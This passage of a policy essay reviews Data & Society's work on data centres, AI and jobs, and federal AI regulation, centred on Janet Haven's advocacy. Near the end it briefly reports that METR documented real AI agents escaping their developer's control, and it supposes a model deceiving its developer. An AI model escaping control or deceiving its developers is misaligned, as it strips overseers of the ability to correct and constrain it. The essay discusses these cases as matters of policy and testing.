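Data & Society's main recent work on communities is about data centres, the buildings that house AI's computers. *The Hidden Costs of AI* explains that researchers first studied the centres' environmental effects in California and Virginia. They then turned to Pennsylvania, where technology and energy companies, unions and politicians were using the state's industrial history and energy supplies to attract investment.

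The resulting report, *The AI Factory*, appeared in September 2026 after about a year and a half of fieldwork across the state. Researchers interviewed people involved in the disputes, including local organisers, and visited old and new industrial sites. In *Pennsylvania is a Swing-State Case Study for Data Center Politics*, Hendrix (2026) spoke to two of the researchers: Maia Woluchem, who now directs Trustworthy Infrastructures, and Ana Carolina de Assis Nunes. Woluchem said the report's title came from an organiser who called a data centre an AI factory, "as extractive as mining".

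The researchers found that promoters and residents drew opposite lessons from the same industrial past. Data & Society's *Data as Destiny in the Steel City* describes a promotional video at a Pittsburgh AI summit in September 2025, which mixed old footage of steelworkers with robot dogs and scientists in lab coats. The video was meant to make data centres look like the continuation of a proud history. Woluchem told Hendrix that for many residents that history included traumatic experiences, and that being reminded of it made them more suspicious. But a man Data & Society met on a visit to the old Bethlehem Steel works looked out over the furnaces and said he missed it every day.

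The report also found little evidence of job growth and warned that data centres could repeat an old pattern of industry exploiting its neighbours, according to the summary in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Pennsylvania's AI Boom Is Repeating Old Patterns of Exploitation* (2026). Hannah Sassaman, a Philadelphia organiser who opposes the projects and was not speaking for the institute, gave Hendrix the city planning commission's figure of one permanent job for every 5,000 square feet. At that rate, a building of 500,000 square feet would have 100 permanent jobs. Construction would need many more workers, which may be why some unions support the projects.

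Fieldwork is good evidence on why people distrust the promise of data centre jobs, but poor evidence on whether the promise is true. Testing it requires comparing employment, including at local suppliers, in places with and without data centres. Bahar and Wright (2026) complained in August, in *New evidence on data center employment effects*, that the debate lacked crucial jobs data.

The political recommendation depends less on the numbers. In *Pennsylvania's Power*, Sum and Woluchem (2026) oppose state legislation that would speed up projects by weakening local authority. A township that can refuse permission is a forum with real power, which the residents who attended AIMLab's sessions in San José lacked. Local control has a drawback that the institute could take more seriously. Electricity grids serve whole regions, and a town that turns away a data centre may send it to a poorer town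 that feels unable to refuse.

### Interviews and payroll records

Interviews can show how a job changes, but they cannot measure how many jobs disappear, because interviewees are seldom a representative sample and cannot describe jobs that employers decided not to advertise.

In August 2025 the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen published *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a study of payroll records from ADP, a large US payroll company. They compared occupations in which AI can do many of the tasks, such as software development and customer service, with less exposed ones. Since late 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% in the most exposed occupations relative to the least exposed, an estimate they later raised to 16%. There was no such fall among older workers in the same occupations.

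Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found much smaller effects in Denmark. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, also from 2025, they surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They could rule out all but very small average effects from AI chatbots. The two results are compatible because a sharp fall in entry-level hiring can leave the average across all workers almost unchanged, and because the studies cover different countries and periods. Both predate the far more capable AI agents of 2026.

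The losses in the American figures were in entry-level jobs, the ones Mateescu and colleagues feared for. Neither study found a general collapse in employment, which Labor Futures warns against assuming.

The evidence on pay fits less well. If employers were using AI to devalue skilled work, wages in exposed occupations should eventually fall, but the Stanford economists found that the adjustment had come mainly through employment rather than pay. It may be too early for wages to have fallen, or employers may find it easier to leave a post empty than to cut salaries. Mateescu and colleagues also write that large employers have used AI as an excuse for layoffs. The payroll records don't include employers' motives, but the Stanford estimates account for changes that affect a whole firm, so general cost-cutting is unlikely to explain all of the decline in employment among young workers.

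Payroll data would miss much of what Labor Futures studies. If a translator now corrects a machine's drafts for the same salary, the data would show no change, whatever she thinks of the job. Akanegbu's question about training would be easier to answer with numbers. A popular course could assign places by lottery, and two years later researchers could compare the earnings of applicants who got in with those of applicants who didn't. If the course made no difference to earnings, interviews like hers would be the best way to find out why.

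## How Haven has used the research to argue for AI policy

The institute's researchers seldom study how much governments should worry about dangers that AI has not yet caused, but Haven has had to apply their work to that question. On 6 December 2023 she spoke at one of the US Senate's AI Insight Forums, where Senator Chuck Schumer and three colleagues heard from company heads, researchers and policy experts. Her session covered *catastrophic risk*, the possibility that advanced AI causes very large-scale harm, including through loss of human control.

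### The argument to the Senate

Haven began *Written Statement of Janet Haven* (2023) with harms that others had already documented. AI was damaging workers' prospects, using scarce water and energy, and producing racially biased medical treatment. It was also contributing to civil rights abuses in policing and arbitrary decisions about benefits. She accepted that a catastrophe was possible, but thought hypothetical threats "unprovable and unfalsifiable" and saw no empirical reason for Congress to focus mainly on them.

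Haven also argued that if Congress required testing, transparency and impact assessments to deal with present harms, government could notice new dangers as they appeared. For instance, if developers had to disclose the sources of their training data, it would be easier to identify what to exclude so that a model could not produce instructions for chemical weapons. This argument gave people who worry about catastrophe a reason to agree with her.

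She also wanted government to remain able to reject a system, or stop using it, if testing shows that it is unsafe, ineffective or in breach of people's rights. Haven called this option irreplaceable, including for people worried about existential threats. Refusal works much better against ordinary harms than against existential ones. A housing agency that rejects faulty screening software protects its own applicants, even if other agencies use it. But if one laboratory holds back a dangerous model and a competitor releases a similar one, the public is hardly safer.

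The last part of the statement was about *alignment*, which in the technology industry usually means making a system behave as its developer intended. Haven pointed out that the developer may intend something bad, or something profitable that damages democracy, and that better engineering cannot fix this. She wanted Congress to make developers consult communities from a system's design to its retirement, even if that sometimes meant putting public input ahead of business interests.

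Haven is right that technical alignment cannot settle whether a purpose is just. But a community could choose an excellent purpose and still get a system that pursues something else, and consultation would not correct that. Congress would need both technical alignment work and community consultation.

### What the institute's research supports

Only four of the statement's 26 footnotes link to Data & Society's own work.

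| Claim | Institute work cited | Other sources cited |
|---|---|---|
| AI already harms workers | An explainer on algorithmic management and a publication on worker data | None |
| AI already causes harm in medicine, benefits, policing and the environment | None | Scientific papers, journalism, a book and a talk |
| No evidence justifies focusing mainly on doomsday scenarios | None | A review of the evidence, a philosophy article and a magazine article |
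| Americans want action on present harms | None | Opinion polling |
| Impact assessments would help with old and new risks | *Assembling Accountability* | None |
| Testing can reveal dangerous abilities | None | A paper on AI and chemistry |
| The public should help govern AI | A policy brief on participation and a study of AI in everyday work | Papers on participation and on developers' own experiments with it |

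The institute's research supports what Haven told senators about workers, assessments and participation, but her ranking of present harms above future ones is based on other people's work and her own judgement.

One of those sources, Rose Hadshar's 2023 review of the evidence on power-seeking AI, found no public examples of power-seeking in real systems, as Haven's claim requires. But Hadshar also thought the evidence was concerning enough that the risk was difficult to dismiss.

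The statement's comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker still. Haven wrote that earlier politicians were right to fear a nuclear apocalypse because they had clear evidence of what the weapons did. That evidence came from the two cities the United States had already destroyed. Nobody had evidence of a full nuclear war, so the governments that tried to prevent one were acting on a forecast.

### The comment to the White House

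Five months before the forum, Data & Society had sent the White House science office a broader set of proposals in its *Response to the White House OSTP Request for Information* (2023). Brian J. Chen, Sorelle Friedler and Serena Oduro signed it, but Haven did not.

They argued that managing risk is not enough, because a risk is only a probability and some harms are close to certain. As examples, they cited the energy that language models consume and the poor pay of the people who label data for them, and they called these harms intrinsic to the technology. The poor pay can't be intrinsic, since the same comment asks the government to turn data work into good jobs.

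Their strategy was to choose a social goal first, such as fewer cancer deaths, and support AI only where it could plausibly help. They wanted to ban some uses, including police use of software that supposedly detects emotions. They also wanted people to keep the final say on matters such as medical treatment and hiring, partly to limit job losses.

Federal agencies had to publish inventories of the AI they used, but the Justice Department had left out a tool for assessing prisoners in which its own research institute had found racial bias. The most practical proposal came from Chen and his colleagues, who wanted agencies to add impact assessments and bias tests to the inventories. They also asked the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, to apply the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights across the government.

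The comment cited the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC) in support of a sociotechnical approach to AI, and called for federal funding and hiring to build sociotechnical expertise. Haven served on the committee from 2022 to 2025 and chaired its working group on rights, trust and safety, according to Data & Society's *Janet Haven*. The committee's support was therefore not wholly independent of the institute, though she was one of many members.

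### Did the federal rules last?

OMB's memo, issued on 28 March 2024, required agencies to complete an impact assessment before using AI that could affect people's safety or rights. According to Crowell & Moring's *OMB Releases Final Guidance Memo on the Government's Use of AI*, agencies had to state the system's purpose and expected benefit, identify its risks and evaluate the quality of its data. They had until 1 December 2024 to comply or stop using the system, with some exclusions and extensions.

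Haven welcomed the memo the next day in *The OMB Memo Shows That AI Can Be Governed* (2024). The title's claim is fair for the government's own systems, because the White House can give agencies orders, but governing private companies usually takes legislation, which is much harder to get.

The institute had pressed for the memo. In January 2024 it joined eight other groups in asking OMB to state clearly that the rules covered law enforcement and immigration agencies, according to the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Priorities for Office of Management & Budget Memorandum* (2024). OMB later issued such a rule, but that does not prove the request influenced it.

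Friedler and Selbst (2026), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, trace the policy to a decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academia. That advocacy led to the Blueprint, which contributed directly to the memo. In their account, Data & Society was one of many contributors. Friedler worked both in the White House science office and at the institute, so she knows this history well but is not a neutral judge of its importance.

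The Trump administration replaced the memo in April 2025 but kept much of its method. In March, a coalition led by the ACLU (2025), a civil liberties group, had asked the administration to keep the safeguards and pointed out that federal law already required some of them, including the inventories. In the new memo, the administration told agencies to remove bureaucratic obstacles and adopt AI faster, and it dropped a provision for people to opt out of some automated decisions. It kept a set of minimum practices for risky systems, including impact assessments before use. Friedler and Selbst describe the two administrations' memos as sharing an origin.

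Haven has also said that Jennifer Abruzzo treated the institute's research as foundational in an October 2022 memo. Abruzzo was then general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces federal law on unions. In the memo, she urged the board to presume that employers were breaking the law if their surveillance and algorithmic management, taken together, would tend to discourage workers from organising.

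The institute had been publishing on this subject, so Abruzzo's staff plausibly found its work useful. Showing that the work was "foundational" would take testimony from the people who drafted the memo that it changed their position, because lawyers often cite research for a position they already hold. The memo had little lasting effect. The board never adopted the proposal, and Abruzzo's acting successor, William Cowen, rescinded the memo in February 2025.

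### Defending regulation in 2025

By the autumn of 2025, Haven was trying to stop Congress from weakening existing rules. In an article with Chen, she criticized the waivers that Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act would offer AI developers.

Cruz presented the bill as the first step in a "light-touch" strategy, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*. He said it would make safe AI easier to deploy while preserving accountability. A trial with real users could produce the kind of evidence Haven asks for, but a waiver would weaken those users' protection when the developer knows least about what its product will do.

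Haven also wrote *AI's Alarming Trend Toward Illiberalism* with Ami Fields-Meyer for *Foreign Policy*. The subject connects to her earlier years in Central Europe and to the question of whether liberal democracy can lose ground. It is harder to investigate by studying single systems, because two governments can buy the same software and use it very differently.

### What changed by November 2026

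In *Democrats Have A Mandate. They Can't Repeat Congress's Tech Governance Failures* (2026), published after the Democrats won control of Congress in the November 2026 midterms, Haven recalled arguing at her Senate appearance that Congress should govern present harms and so build "the muscle" to guard against a catastrophic loss of control.

That is accurate but omits her earlier scepticism. In 2023 Haven told senators that uncontrollable superintelligence belonged to "the realm of thought experiments" and should not distract them. In 2026 she asked Congress, as a minimum, to protect both safety and rights, secure Americans' "social, economic, *and* existential" future, and take steps against catastrophic risk. She did not explain why preventing catastrophe, previously a possible by-product of good regulation, had become a goal of its own.

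Haven still distrusted the industry, and she blamed both parties for giving in to its money and its warnings about innovation and national security. After the 2018 Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy harvested data from up to 87 million Facebook users, Congress held hearings but never passed a federal privacy law. The Insight Forums ended in a 2024 roadmap that asked committees to consider various concerns. By her own account, the forum at which she spoke produced no law. Lobbying is probably part of the reason, although Congress also struggles to pass laws that no rich industry opposes.

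Haven read the election as a majority taking a stand against the technology industry. Marwick (2026), the institute's research director, also thought the industry's power was high on voters' minds, but in *A New Agenda for Tech Regulation Beyond AI* she listed the cost of living, tariffs, President Trump's unpopularity and the war on Iran among the other causes of the result. Democrats can claim a mandate to do something about AI, but they can't tell from the vote which of the institute's proposals to adopt.

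### The agenda for the new Congress

*A Public Interest AI Agenda for the Incoming Congress*, by Data & Society's researchers, supplied the detail that Haven's article lacked. Guillaud (2026) summarised it for French readers in *Pour une IA au service de l'intérêt public*.

To address catastrophic risk, the agenda proposes a safety law for frontier models, the most capable AI models. The law would require independent tests based on federal safety standards, particularly for models that pose high risks. Congress would also pay for a secure shared facility where regulators and outside researchers could examine the models. This improves on the 2023 statement, in which Haven asked for "rigorous testing" without saying who would do it or how they would get access.

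Chatbot operators would have to tell users that they are talking to an AI, detect signs of suicidal thinking and refer people to a helpline. They would also have to accept outside audits and run a public system for reporting incidents. If the reports and audits revealed serious harm, federal authorities could suspend a chatbot or some of its features, whereas New York's hiring law gives the city no comparable power.

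The proposals on data centres follow most directly from the institute's fieldwork. States and towns would get the means to negotiate, limit or ban projects, and developers could no longer use non-disclosure agreements to keep the details secret. The agenda also includes proposals to make unionising easier, pass a federal privacy law that limits data collection, and restore research funding that the Trump administration cut. Its measures against fraud include a ban on cryptocurrency cash machines and more responsibility for social media platforms, where at least 30% of American scams begin.

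Marwick separately called for more capacity at the regulators and for laws that give researchers access to companies' data. The agenda depends on both, because independent tests are of little use if nobody at the agency receiving the results can interpret them.

### Can government wait for evidence?

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), AI researchers Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warn that if lawmakers set too high a standard of evidence, they will systematically neglect the risks that are hardest to study. Companies also control much of the information that researchers would need. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent decades asking for more research to delay regulation.

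Casper and his colleagues still consider evidence important, and they want the first AI regulations to produce it, for example by making developers document their systems and report what goes wrong. Haven's proposal to the Senate was similar. But in 2023 she treated the lack of evidence as a reason to give catastrophic risk a lower priority, even though evidence was scarce partly because Congress had not passed the rules she was asking for.

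In 2023, the concern that AI systems could escape their developer's control rested mostly on argument and small experiments. The evaluation group METR has since documented real systems doing so, in its August 2026 investigation of OpenAI's agents.

Haven answers the objection by arguing that general rules on testing would catch new dangers as well as old ones. In her Senate statement she cited researchers who had tested whether generative AI could help create poisons and biological weapons, and who understood the threat better as a result. It's a good example, but those researchers already suspected the danger and designed a test for it. A bias audit would not reveal that a model can help make a poison. The residents AIMLab consulted in San José understood parking enforcement very well, but nobody would expect them to discover that a model was deceiving its developer.

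Timing is also a problem. Haven wanted tests before deployment, but a system that can cause damage during testing needs controls earlier.

The institution carries over from one risk to another, although the tests would have to be different. An agency with the power to demand access, the staff to understand what it finds and the authority to stop a release could use all three on a biased benefits system or a dangerous frontier model. Haven's claim about building muscle is convincing in this limited sense, and the agenda's separate proposal for frontier models strengthens it.

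### The case against tighter controls

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours faster adoption of AI, worries more about what regulation would prevent. In its *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026), Daniel Castro described two possible alliances in the new Congress. Progressive Democrats and populist Republicans could unite to curb large technology companies and slow AI, or more pragmatic members of both parties could strengthen American leadership and speed up adoption so that people see real benefits.

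Castro opened the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (2026) with warnings from two Anthropic researchers, one of whom had just resigned, that AI could kill everyone. He argues that safety need not slow progress. Delay also does harm, which Haven rarely discusses. If a tool that detects cancer earlier reaches hospitals a year late, some patients who could have lived will die.

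How much this counts against the institute's agenda depends on the proposal. Letting towns ban data centres could slow AI down, and some supporters hope it will. Money for public science would speed up some research. Independent tests of a few frontier models fall in between, since testers could do much of the work while a developer runs its own checks. The tests would cause a long delay mainly if the testers found a serious problem.

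Congress would also have to decide which models to test. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), by Michelle Lopes Maldonado, warns that a broad definition of a frontier model would burden fairly harmless systems. A narrow definition also has dangers, as New York found when it let employers decide whether the hiring law covered their software. Congress could avoid that mistake by having a regulator decide which models count and revise the list as the technology improves.
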